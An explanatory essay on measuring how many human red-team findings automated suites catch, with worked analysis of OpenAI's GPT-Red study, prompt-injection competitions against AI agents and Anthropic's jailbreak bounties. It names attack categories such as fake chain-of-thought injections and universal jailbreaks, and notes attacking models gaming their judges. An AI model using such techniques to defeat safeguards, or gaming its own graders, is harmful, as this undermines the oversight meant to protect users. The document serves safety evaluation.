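# Why AI developers rarely publish comparisons of automated and human red teaming

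## What a comparison of automated and human red teaming would show

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm, so that its developer can fix weaknesses before someone exploits them. People can attack the system by hand, or programs can generate attacks and run them in bulk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use both methods and have written a good deal about each, but they seldom publish how many of the weaknesses found by people were also found by programs.

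A human campaign is a limited period in which people from inside or outside the company red-team a given system. The testers vary a lot. For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals in fields ranging from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education, according to *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Microsoft drew mostly on its own staff when it prepared Bing Chat, its first product built on GPT-4. More than 20 specialists probed the raw model, and later more than 50 tested the application in weekly rounds. The testers described in Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) include child-safety and election specialists, biosecurity and cybersecurity experts, crowdworkers, and the thousands of people, many without technical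 training, who attacked several companies' models at a public challenge in 2023.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI runs a red-teaming campaign with outside testers. Staff decide which risks matter most for the new system and pick testers to suit those risks. They give the testers either an early version without safeguards, to learn what the model can do, or a finished product, to learn what gets past the safeguards. Testers receive instructions and an interface, and each one usually records the prompt, the response, the type of problem, a risk level and the reasons for it.

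An automated suite is the set of programs, stored prompts and attacking models that a developer uses to test a system without a person writing each attack. Stored prompts are the simplest part, because the developer can replay them against every new version. Programs produce more prompts by filling in templates or rewording old ones. An attacking model writes an attack, reads the target's response and tries again. A fixed rule or a second model then judges whether each attack worked, because there are too many responses for people to read. In an early Google DeepMind experiment described in the Forum's case studies, attacking models produced about 500,000 questions. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) puts the training run for OpenAI's July 2026 attacking model, also called GPT-Red, on the same scale as some of the company's largest runs of that type.

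### How human findings become automated tests

According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI staff review the testers' records after a campaign and check whether an existing policy covers each example and, if so, whether the output broke it. Where no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. They can then use the testers' prompts as seeds for an automated test that they can repeat on later versions with little effort.

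OpenAI followed these steps with its image generator DALL-E 3. In open-ended testing, people found gaps in three areas: images likely to misinform, sexually explicit images and images of self-harm. For selected sub-areas, OpenAI used the testers' prompts as seeds and had GPT-4 write many similar ones. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to the image generator had refused or adequately rewritten each offending prompt. Microsoft similarly used its Bing Chat examples as seeds. At Anthropic, experts first probe a model ad hoc and gradually standardise their testing, and a language model then generates hundreds or thousands of variations.

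OpenAI built these tests only for selected sub-areas, so they leave out some of what the testers learned. Ahmad and colleagues expect that record-keeping will have to change as attacks span many turns or use other tools. A weakness that takes a tester an afternoon of conversation to reach is probably harder to turn into a seed than one exposed by a single prompt, though this is an inference and they do not measure it.

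Converting human findings into stored prompts also complicates any comparison. Once the suite contains a finding, it will tend to catch it again, so a high score on last year's human findings may show only that somebody copied them over. A more useful test is whether the suite would have found the weaknesses from a new campaign before staff added them. Replaying human attacks on a new model does not test this either. Wallace and colleagues reran a set of human-written prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads while it works) on GPT-5.6, and the model resisted them all. The result is evidence about GPT-5.6, but it does not show which of those attacks GPT-Red would have found without help.

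### Findings, attack success rate and recall

A finding is one distinct weakness, counted after staff have merged repeated demonstrations of it. If three testers use forty prompts to get in by the same route, that is one finding. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly measures an automated attacker by the unique, validated vulnerabilities it finds per unit of time, a figure that does not rise just because the attacker produces more prompts. How finely to split weaknesses is a judgement call, and every count that follows depends on it.

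Attack success rate is the share of attempts or scenarios in which an attack works. The choice of unit can change the number enormously. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, went back to 160 prompts from an earlier study of harmful requests. That study had reported a success rate of 31% per prompt for Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model, when each prompt got a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 responses to each prompt, with the model's randomness setting turned well up, and counted a prompt as successful if any one response complied. They got 83%. The two groups used different judges, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but much of the jump is plain arithmetic. If an attack works with probability *p* on one try, it works at least once in *K* independent tries with probability

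1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

so a 1% chance on one try becomes a 98% chance over 392 tries. Developers use both units. In OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post about the attacking model, the comparison with people counts scenarios, while a chart of successive models averages over attempts.

Recall is the share of the human campaign's findings that the automated suite also found. If *H* is the set of human findings and *A* the set of findings from the suite, then

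recall = |*H* ∩ *A*| / |*H*|

Suppose people find ten weaknesses in a chatbot. An automated suite makes 10,000 attempts and 6,000 succeed, all through the same one of those ten weaknesses. Its attack success rate is 60%, but its recall, the share of the ten weaknesses it found, is 10%. If the developer fixes that weakness and reruns the suite, the success rate drops to zero even though the other nine weaknesses remain. Another suite might succeed only 90 times in 10,000 attempts, ten times through each of nine weaknesses, which gives a success rate of 0.9% and a recall of 90%.

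Recall is also limited because it counts only the weaknesses that human testers found, and they miss some. A third suite might catch only one of the ten human findings, for a recall of 10%, but also find fifty weaknesses that the testers missed. A full comparison would report those fifty too, and a developer could fairly object to anyone who quoted the 10% without them.

In published experiments with automated attackers, too, a higher success rate can come with fewer distinct weaknesses found. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) point out in *AutoPI* that attack success rate measures how often a target breaks, not in how many different ways. They cite results from *ASPIRE* (2026), another automated red-teaming system. When ASPIRE only refined existing attacks, its success rate was 5.5 points higher than when it only looked for new ones, but it found 24 unique vulnerabilities instead of 81. Similarly,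 of three defences they discuss from the same work, the one that cut the success rate most removed 12.5% of the unique vulnerabilities, while another removed 18.8%. None of these figures measures recall, because there was no list of human-found vulnerabilities to check against. ASPIRE also counts each combination of consequence, method and environment as a separate vulnerability.

One cause of the split is how developers train attacking models. Training that rewards only success favours attacks that have already worked. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a small open attacking model against a small open defender in three separate runs. By the end, the share of test behaviours on which the attacker's first try succeeded had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points, depending on the run. Meanwhile, the average spread among its attacks on the same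 behaviour had fallen to about 62% of its starting level. This is thin evidence on its own, because there were only 26 test behaviours, Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, and the spread of attack texts is only a proxy for the number of weaknesses they reach.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI saw the same narrowing of attacks when they trained an attacker against a single defender, but they report that training against many different defenders encouraged more varied attacks. Developers therefore seem able to reduce the risk of low recall in automated testing. A developer can learn how much of that risk remains in a particular suite only by comparing the suite with an independent list of findings.

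### Why a developer needs to know what its suite misses

Google DeepMind (2025) said it automated attacks on its Gemini models because manual search was slow and inefficient, and OpenAI gave the difficulty of scaling human exercises as a reason for building GPT-Red. A developer that replaces human testing with automated testing before a launch needs to know what the automated suite misses, and it cannot learn that from the suite's own output. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *GreyZone* that when an automated test finds no violation, either the system resisted or the tool failed to exercise a weakness. They assembled 46 attack scenarios in 10 open-source applications to test the testing tools themselves.

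Damianakis and Psounis cite a result for Gemini 3.8 Flash that suggests how much a general search can miss. The model resisted an adaptive automated attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker was restricted to a single family of techniques. They take this as a sign that a general search does not exhaust each technique. That seems right, and it means the 60% overstated how robust the model was.

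None of these companies claims to have dropped human testing. OpenAI plans to scale GPT-Red alongside human and third-party red teaming, and Google (2026) pairs automated adversarial testing with oversight by human experts. Of the 15 red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. Those interviews predate GPT-Red, so they are weak evidence about current practice.

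The recall figure still matters if people stay involved. Ahmad and colleagues hope that automated methods will let human testers concentrate on the areas where their time is most useful. To choose those areas well, a developer has to know in which categories the automated suite is weak. Wallace and colleagues also concede in a footnote that humans may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red did not consider, and a recall figure would measure how often they do.

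### Three situations that look alike from outside

Outsiders will rarely find recall in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing, risks and safeguards. The absence of recall could have three different explanations.

1. The developer made no comparison. People and programs tested the system, perhaps in different months and on different versions, and nobody matched the two lists of findings.

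2. The developer made the comparison and withheld it. Somebody inside the company knows the recall figure, or could work it out in an afternoon from a spreadsheet.

3. The developer published a comparison in a form that does not give recall. OpenAI's post on GPT-Red, for instance, gives the share of scenarios in which each side succeeded, 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for people, and those two percentages fit any overlap from none to complete.

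Anyone who reads a published comparison can see whether it lacks recall. When no comparison is published, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer never ran one or kept it private, unless someone at the company talks about it. A similar problem affects the instructions given to red teamers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviews 228 publicly available works, 38 on manual red teaming and 190 on automated approaches. Some of those works release their instructions in full, and others withhold them to guard against misuse. A third group mentions red teaming without describing the instructions, so readers cannot tell whether they were left out from caution or neglect.

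The later sections test each explanation for the lack of published comparisons against these three situations, because few explanations fit them all. The cost of a paired campaign, in which people and programs attack the same version under the same rules, could explain why nobody made a comparison, but not why a developer withheld one it had finished. Concern about misuse, contracts with testers and fear of bad publicity explain withholding more directly, though a developer that expects trouble over a result may also decide not to measure it.

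## Which comparisons have been published, and what they leave out

Four comparisons published between April 2025 and July 2026 tested human and automated attackers on the same, or nearly the same, AI systems. None reports recall, but readers can calculate a rough version from the published numbers for three of the four.

Only one of the four comparisons is a developer's test of its own model. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-Red had beaten human red teamers at prompt injection against GPT-5.1. Nine months earlier, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) had reported nearly the reverse, with people as a group beating an automated search. Its authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but it was a research project that attacked 12 published defences, and no developer was using it to decide whether to release a product. The other two comparisons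 come from Dreadnode, which runs an online red-teaming platform, and Faculty, which tests models for AI developers.

It therefore seems fair to say that developers rarely publish these comparisons. These four are not a complete list, and a developer may have run others that it never released.

### Whose score counts as the human score

Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. They also built an automated search, in which a language model kept rewriting its attacks based on feedback from the target. The two exercises overlapped on 29 scenarios. Each scenario combined a task from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for AI agents that use tools, with a model and a defence.

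People broke all 29 scenarios, and the search broke 69% of them within 800 queries. But the human score counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it. Up to about 500 people tried each one, each with a separate query budget, while the search had a single run. The researchers acknowledge this and expect that the search would do much better with several independent runs, because its results varied so much between runs. If the search had a 69% chance of breaking each scenario on each run, three runs would break about 97% of them. The real gain would be smaller because the search would tend to fail repeatedly on the harder scenarios.

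Individually, however, only one of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios did better than the search, breaking 75% of the scenarios. This ranking is uncertain because participants put more effort into some scenarios than others.

OpenAI took its human score from a different competition, which the security company Gray Swan AI ran in late 2025 with sponsorship from developers and the UK AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, they had to make an agent take a harmful action without any sign of it in the agent's reply to the user.

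OpenAI rebuilt these scenarios internally, removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. The paper by Wallace and colleagues plots the scores without stating them in the text, so the figures of 84% of scenarios for GPT-Red and 13% for people come from OpenAI's post on GPT-Red.

The 13% is very unlikely to be the share of scenarios that people collectively broke. Gray Swan built a benchmark from the competition's successful attacks, keeping at most nine per model in each scenario. The benchmark includes 109 attacks on GPT-5.1. Twelve scenarios would yield at most 108, so people must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios (32%).

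The 13% figure also doesn't look like the share of attempts that worked. Only 8.5% of attempts succeeded even against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model in the competition. Wallace and colleagues call their measure an average attack success rate, but they do not explain what they averaged on the human side. OpenAI may have replayed stored human attacks on GPT-5.1 and found that 13% of them worked. The full benchmark contains 2,679 attacks, and people had originally aimed only those 109 at GPT-5.1. A replay would therefore compare human attacks designed mostly for other models with those of an automated attacker that could practise on GPT-5.1 itself. That reading fits the paper's description of removing a human attack and generating a replacement, but it fits the post less well, because the post describes people proposing attacks against GPT-5.1.

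OpenAI's 13% and the 100% from Nasr and colleagues measure different things, which explains some of the apparent reversal between October 2025 and July 2026. If OpenAI's human results were pooled the way Nasr and colleagues pooled theirs, the human score would be at least 32% and possibly much higher, though GPT-Red may well still have scored higher.

GPT-Red also had better access to its target than the competitors did. It could send a draft attack to GPT-5.1, read what the model did and revise. The tool OpenAI built for this can also return the probabilities the target assigned to its own words, along with feedback from judging models. Competitors could also see the agent's replies and revise an attack before submitting it for judging, but Dziemian and colleagues do not mention giving them any such probabilities.

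Wallace and colleagues give some idea of how much access to the target matters. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model without GPT-Red's special training, roughly matched the human score when it wrote a single attack with no access to the target, and did far better once it could query GPT-5.1. GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries, so its training also helped. GPT-Red also tended to use more queries.

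GPT-5.1 received fairly little human testing. The organisers included it only in the second of the competition's two main waves, and it received fewer attempts than the other models. Participants chose their own targets from a list of disguised names, and the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. The organisers ran GPT-5.1 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. If OpenAI had GPT-Red attack a version with reasoning switched on, the human participants and GPT-Red were attacking somewhat different systems.

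The paper denies in a footnote that GPT-Red is universally better than people, so its claim is narrower than readers might assume from the headline number. OpenAI also tested GPT-Red against a coding agent and an office vending machine, but those tests had no human attackers for comparison.

### Where human testing ends and automation begins

It is clear who wrote each attack in the GPT-Red experiment, but much less clear in the data for *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), which came from Dreadnode's platform, Crucible. In Crucible's challenges, users try to extract a secret from a protected language model or otherwise defeat its restrictions. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 of these challenges. They could type into a chat window or write code that sent attacks automatically.

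The paper's main result is that automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Each result counts one user's whole effort on one challenge, regardless of the number of attempts. Mulla and colleagues classed 347 of these efforts as automated, but 187 of them mixed automated and manual sessions. These hybrid efforts succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the 160 purely automated ones. The totals don't show whether a hybrid user's code found the weakness or only completed an idea the user had already tried by hand.

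Mulla and colleagues also had to guess which sessions were automated. They labelled a session automated if it contained more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and manual if it contained ten or fewer. They used classifiers and language models to sort the rest. They think this probably mislabelled some manual sessions as automated.

A bigger problem is that these rules classify sessions as automated partly because they are persistent. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. Someone who gave up on a puzzle after eight tries counts as a manual failure. Across the whole dataset, about 2% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance, eight tries would produce a success 15% of the time and 472 tries would almost always produce one. Real attempts are not independent and challenges differ widely in difficulty, but the number of attempts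 alone could explain a larger gap in success rates than the one observed.

Users also chose their own method instead of being assigned one at random. Mulla and colleagues point out that few people will write code for a puzzle they can solve by hand in five minutes, so automation is used more on the harder challenges. That should lower its success rate. But people who can write attack code are probably better attackers already, which would raise it. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

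Faculty's trial controlled for some of this by having the same people use both methods. *Beyond manual red teaming* (Clarke, 2026) describes ARES, a tool that Faculty developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. ARES generates opening questions on a topic that an expert chooses, simulates long conversations with the target model and scores each one for risk. It feeds the higher-scoring questions into the next round. The expert can then read the most worrying conversations and take over any of them.

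Seven biology experts from SecureBio tested two models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B, with ARES in one session and an ordinary chat interface in another. Faculty varied the order of the sessions. Working by hand, the experts had a median of five conversations per session, though some ran to 50 messages. With ARES, they generated hundreds of conversations. Their risk scores were generally higher with ARES, but not all of the increases were statistically significant. The most consistent increase was in how readily the models helped with hazardous requests.

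Faculty ran a small test comparing experts who used ARES with experts who worked manually, and measured how dangerous the conversations looked. Clarke cautions that the higher scores with ARES might partly reflect how Faculty set up the test. Participants had mixed trust in the automatic scoring, and manual work remained better for creative or highly contextual exploration.

Those conversations are the ones most worth checking for recall. The seven experts held a median of five manual conversations each, so one person could compare them all with ARES's output. Clarke reports no such comparison and lists measures of coverage as an open research question. He also leaves open whether the approach works on models with stronger safeguards than these two.

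### Estimating recall from the published numbers

Treating each scenario as one finding gives a partial measure of recall. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, people broke all 29 scenarios and the search broke 20, so the search's success rate of 69% is also its recall by scenario. Nasr and colleagues do not describe it that way, but no other published figure comes as close to the one this comparison needs.

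The recall figure depends on people having broken all 29 scenarios, but the competition results in the same paper show human success rates of 0.0% for three combinations of model and defence. These findings may not conflict, because the competition counted an attack only if the agent also completed the user's legitimate task, a condition the main analysis drops. The three combinations also may not be among the 29. Still, if people failed on some of the scenarios under the stricter rule, the recall figure would change.

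Recall is much higher on Crucible, at 96%. Mulla and colleagues list success rates for each challenge, which show that manual users solved 28 of the 30 and users with some automation solved 27 of those 28. Only about two users with automation tried the one that group missed. Users with automation also solved two challenges that nobody solved by hand, though the paper's text mentions a manual solving time for one of them, so the count may be off by one. This calculation counts the 187 hybrid efforts as automated, so manual work may account for some of the 27 solved challenges.

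The competition data give only a lower bound on GPT-Red's recall by scenario. If OpenAI's copy contained the same 41 scenarios and its 84% figure counts distinct scenarios, GPT-Red failed in about seven of them. People broke at least 13, so GPT-Red must have broken at least six of the same ones, a recall of 46% or more.

| Comparison | Human result | Automated result | Same system? | Recall reported? | Rough recall by scenario |
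|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues, April 2025 | 47.6% of users' efforts at a challenge | 69.5%, including hybrids | Same challenges, but the model behind some of them changed | No | 27 of 28 (96%) |
| Nasr and colleagues, October 2025 | 100% of 29 scenarios pooled; 75% for the best individual | 69% | Yes | No | 20 of 29 (69%) |
| Clarke, June 2026 | Experts' risk scores with a chat interface | Generally higher scores when experts used ARES | Yes | No | Not possible to estimate |
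| Wallace and colleagues, July 2026 | 13% | 84% of scenarios | Same model, in OpenAI's copy of the scenarios | No | At least 6 of 13 (46%), if the scenarios match |

None of these numbers measures how good automated red teaming is in general, because the automated side was a hobbyist who wrote code in one case and a model trained at the scale of some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs in another.

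Recall by scenario is also a poor measure of recall by finding, because one scenario can contain several findings. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, competitors produced 265 successful attacks against a defence called Spotlighting, all using the same pairing of a user's task with an attacker's goal, tried on several models. Those attacks may exploit two distinct weaknesses or twenty, but the search would get full credit for the scenario by finding any one of them. Its recall by finding could therefore be far below 69%.

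The error can also go in the opposite direction. Dziemian and colleagues looked for successful attacks with almost identical wording. The largest group contained 63 attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If those 63 exploit one underlying weakness, an automated attacker that missed it might fail in 21 scenarios but miss only one finding.

Categories of attack offer another rough check. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the human attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful, which worked in 4.3% of 13,878 attempts, was "fake chain of thought", named after the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. OpenAI reports that an early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack with the same name, and Wallace and colleagues describe it as independently novel at the time. People and GPT-Red therefore seem to have found this category separately. A couple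 of the other categories in the GPT-Red paper's appendices, such as disguising forbidden text and imitating system instructions, also have obvious counterparts on the human list.

Matching by label like this is weak evidence, especially since many of OpenAI's examples involve attacks that a user types directly, while the competition dealt with instructions hidden in outside material. But it shows that someone with both sets of attacks could report overlap by category without publishing any of them. The GPT-Red appendices contain example attacks, benchmark descriptions and a chart of success against the number of queries, but no such comparison.

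### Human and automated results published separately

Sometimes human and automated red teaming results for the same model are both public but appear in different documents, as with Claude Opus 4.5. In Gray Swan's competition, people broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios, the lowest share of any model. Gray Swan also makes an automated attacker called Shade, and Dziemian and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 as an example of a developer using it. Their paper does not compare the two sets of results, although Gray Swan supplied both tests.

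OpenAI does report its results for GPT-5.6 together. GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts on that model in the competition's scenarios, and none of the stored human attacks worked. However, GPT-Red could probe GPT-5.6 and adapt, while the human attacks dated from 2025 and were written by people who had never seen the model. People with access to it might have found attacks that worked, so these results are not further evidence that GPT-Red outperforms human red teamers.

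OpenAI's statements about novelty also imply a comparison. In a post on advancing red teaming with people and AI, OpenAI wrote that automated red teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that did not work. In a later post on protecting its Atlas browser from prompt injection, OpenAI said its automated attacker could discover "novel, realistic prompt-injection attacks". Before calling an attack novel, someone at the company presumably checked it against a collection of known ones. That check shows which attacks the program found that people had not. Measuring recall requires the same collection, but to find which known attacks the program missed.

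OpenAI appears to have the data it needs to answer that question for GPT-5.1. Gray Swan gave each participating developer the complete attack data on its own models, so OpenAI should have every human attack the competition recorded against GPT-5.1. OpenAI also generated GPT-Red's attacks on that model in its copy of the same scenarios. Xiangyu Qi, an OpenAI researcher, co-wrote both papers. To calculate recall, staff would have to merge the duplicates within each set of attacks and decide which of the remaining attacks exploit the same weakness. Neither the GPT-Red paper nor the post mentions whether anyone has tried this.

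## Running a paired campaign and paying for it

Suppose a developer runs a paired campaign. It hires 20 experts to attack its chatbot for a working week and runs its automated suite against the same chatbot under the same rules. After staff merge duplicates, the experts have 40 findings and the suite has 60. Reviewers decide that 26 weaknesses appear on both lists, so the suite's recall is 26/40, or 65%. A mistake at almost any stage can shift that figure by several points, and readers couldn't detect it from the figure alone.

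### Freezing the system and fixing the rules

The developer first freezes everything that affects whether an attack works, including the model, its hidden instructions, its tools, the filters around it and the setting that controls how random its answers are. A case in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) shows why freezing the model alone is not enough. Anthropic had paid outsiders to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. One report seemed to defeat the safeguards completely. The cause was a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after a classifier had flagged the answer. A suite running against an internal copy without the bug would have missed that weakness, lowering its recall.

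An internal copy can also be too easy to attack. Wallace and colleagues note that OpenAI's in-house version of the Gray Swan competition omits system-level protections, so attacks succeed more often than they would for real attackers. If human testers attack the protected product while the automated suite attacks the bare model, the suite's measured recall will probably be too high.

Freezing the model is awkward if a tester finds something dangerous early in the campaign, because the developer will want to fix it at once. The developer can patch the public product and keep an unpatched private copy for the campaign. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a similar exercise in ordinary software, where one team finds flaws and leaves them unfixed to see whether a second team finds them too.

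The automated and human campaigns also need the same scope and definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers often compare attack success rates that don't measure the same thing. They liken this to judging a new medical treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate.

Defining a successful attack includes choosing who or what judges it. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes an automated attacker that competed in a tournament where either human annotators or a static analysis tool, a program that checks output against fixed rules, could accept an attack as successful. The tool accounted for most of the accepted attacks, and the annotators accepted none against one defending model. If a program judges the suite's attacks and a person judges the experts' attacks, recall partly measures the difference between the judges.

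Human and automated attackers also both learn to exploit the judge that scores them. In Anthropic's programme, the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the automatic grading, for instance with very long answers that collected points by sheer volume. Nasr and colleagues saw an attacking model raise its score by repeating text instead of defeating the defence. So someone has to check the reported successes by hand. In one automated run in *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), only 5 of 26 findings were real attacks.

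The rules must also define how reliably an attack has to work, because models answer the same prompt differently from one try to the next. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally broken, many failed. On the Claude and GPT models, 50% or a little more succeeded again. If an attack works half the time, reviewers who try it once have a 50% chance of wrongly discarding it. Trying it five times and accepting any success cuts that chance to about 3%.

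### Giving each side a realistic budget

Nasr and colleagues say human and automated attacks are hard to compare in general because people differ enormously in skill and a human attempt costs far more than an automated one.

Open competitions attract both experts and beginners, including some who submit the same attack repeatedly, perhaps with a script. The average participant's results are therefore a poor measure of what a good attacker can do. Recall uses the pooled list of human findings instead of an average, but that list depends heavily on who enters. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks that worked across 21 scenarios, all written by one person. Three smaller groups of similar attacks also had a single author each. If the person who wrote the 63 attacks had not entered, the human results could have looked quite different.

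A weak team can also make a suite look good, because beginners mostly find obvious weaknesses that the suite will probably find too. Experts find obscure ones that it may miss, so a recall figure needs a description of the testers beside it. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022) compared ways of finding flaws in a Java application, using data from a graduate security course. All the students had to do the same tasks, and there were enough students that one very good or very bad performer could not decide the result. A developer could likewise give each expert the same scope and hours, then recalculate recall with each expert left out in turn.

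The difference in how long each attempt takes is harder to handle. A person might spend an hour on an attack that a program could write and send in seconds. The comparison will therefore favor people if the developer counts attempts and the program if the developer counts hours. Nasr and colleagues warn that a program may make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person and still be quicker or find more successful attacks.

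This is a serious problem for judging whether people or programs are better attackers, but a less serious one for measuring recall. A developer measuring recall wants to know what its suite would miss in a normal pre-launch run, so each side needs a realistic budget, but the two budgets need not be equal. Reporting recall at several points, such as after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 queries, would still help distinguish a suite that only needs more time from one that has stopped finding anything new, since the two need different remedies.

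Payment rules also influence what people look for. Nasr and colleagues scored each success as 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used and paid $200 for the shortest working attack on each challenge, which rewarded polishing a known attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes later tests in which Anthropic raised its rewards for universal jailbreaks, meaning single methods that get past the safeguards on most of a set of forbidden questions, and cut its rewards for narrower attacks. A developer interested in recall would do better to pay for each distinct weakness.

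### Keeping the two sides apart

Neither side should see the other's results until both have finished. Experts who read the suite's output may copy it or avoid repeating it, and engineers who see the experts' findings may, in good faith, add them to the suite.

Human findings that staff copied into the suite before the campaign also inflate recall. Suppose 10 of the 26 matches in the invented case came from prompts that last year's testers wrote. Without those 10 weaknesses, 16 matches remain out of 30 human findings, and recall falls from 65% to 53%. The developer should freeze the suite before the experts start, record where each stored test came from, and calculate recall with and without the tests that people supplied.

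Even good records will not show every way that human and automated attacks influence each other. An attacking model may have read published human attacks during its training. Some participants in Anthropic's first bounty programme used other language models to develop their attacks. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for one of the later systems, with a lot of effort and the help of automated tools. Banning such tools would keep automation out of the human campaign but make it less realistic, since real attackers use them. It seems better to allow them and log their use.

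Past use of a suite in training can instead lower recall. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI has used early versions of GPT-Red to train each of its production models since GPT-5.2. Each new model has therefore already learned to resist many of the attacks GPT-Red tends to find, so the weaknesses left for people to find are disproportionately ones it misses. Low recall on such a model could mean that earlier automated testing was effective.

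### Turning records into matched findings

After the testing, staff merge duplicates. Software can easily remove exact copies. Dziemian and colleagues did this by comparing digital fingerprints of the attacks, which differ if even one character differs, and had 8,648 successful attacks left. The number of distinct weaknesses presumably lies between that and their 27 broad strategies, a range too wide to be much use. They considered merging attempts in which one person reused a single strategy, but found no right way to do it and left those attempts separate.

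Organisers of prize competitions have little reason to solve this problem. In the agent red-teaming challenge that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK AI Security Institute, the five leading participants tied on 924 "unique breaks" each. Because 924 is exactly 21 times the 44 target behaviours, they had probably broken every available combination of model and behaviour. A participant could reach that total with a few reusable attacks or with hundreds of different ones.

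Even ordinary software flaws are hard to count. *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2013) describes a Firefox flaw that has one entry in Mozilla's security advisories but three in each of two other databases.

These choices change recall. If staff split one of the 26 matched findings into five, recall becomes 30/44, or 68%. If they split one of the missed findings into five, it becomes 26/44, or 59%. Staff could sensibly treat two attacks as the same finding if a single fix would stop both. However, developers often fix models by retraining them, which changes many behaviours at once, so this rule is hard to test. A cruder rule could group attacks by harmful behaviour, route into the system and general technique. Whichever rule staff choose, they should write it down before they see the results.

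Matching is much easier when a weakness has a definite location, unlike a chatbot's tendency to give in after a long conversation. *MobileCybench* (2026) tests how well AI agents find security flaws in mobile apps, where a program can check whether an agent has reached a particular flaw. Agents reached 19 of the 24 flaws on a reference list (79%), counting a flaw as reached if any of several agent set-ups reached it.

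Reviewers should grade severity before anyone matches the lists, so that nobody can quietly downgrade the findings that the suite missed. The number of severe findings can depend on how much detail counts as an answer. Of the 113 reports that outsiders submitted to Anthropic's first programme, nine got answers to more than six of the ten forbidden questions when an answer needed only half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When *Constitutional Classifiers* required full detail, no report got answers to more than five.

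Two reviewers can then match the findings separately, with a third to settle disagreements. They should work from short standard descriptions that leave out the source, date and original wording, since machine-written attacks may have a recognisable style. Recall would be 55% if strict reviewers found 22 matches, but 75% if more generous ones found 30. The developer should therefore record how often the first two reviewers disagreed before the third stepped in.

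### How precise the recall figure is

Even with perfect matching, 40 findings are a small sample. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show the resulting uncertainty in a percentage. For an observed share *p* among *n* findings, it runs between

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.65 and *n* = 40, the range is about 50% to 78%. The calculation treats the 40 findings as independent draws from all the weaknesses that similar campaigns would turn up. Real findings come in clusters, because one expert may find six variations on a favourite theme, so the true uncertainty is larger.

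The interval is even wider for severe findings. Suppose 8 of the 40 are severe and the suite caught 3 of them. Recall for severe findings is then 37.5%, with an interval of about 14% to 69%, so the suite might catch most severe weaknesses or only a few.

To estimate overall recall to within five percentage points either way, the developer would need about 350 human findings, nearly nine times as many. Strong safeguards make it difficult to collect even eight severe ones. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. People found 13 of these in 695,000 queries against one version of Anthropic's safeguards, and only 2 in 226,000 queries against a stronger version. At the second rate, finding eight would take about 900,000 queries. A developer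 with two severe human findings can only report severe recall of 0%, 50% or 100%.

### Estimating what both sides missed

The overlap between the lists also gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses neither side found. Biologists use the same technique, called capture–recapture, to count wild animals. They catch and tag some, release them, then catch a second batch and check what share is tagged. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains the simplest version, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, which researchers have also applied to software faults.

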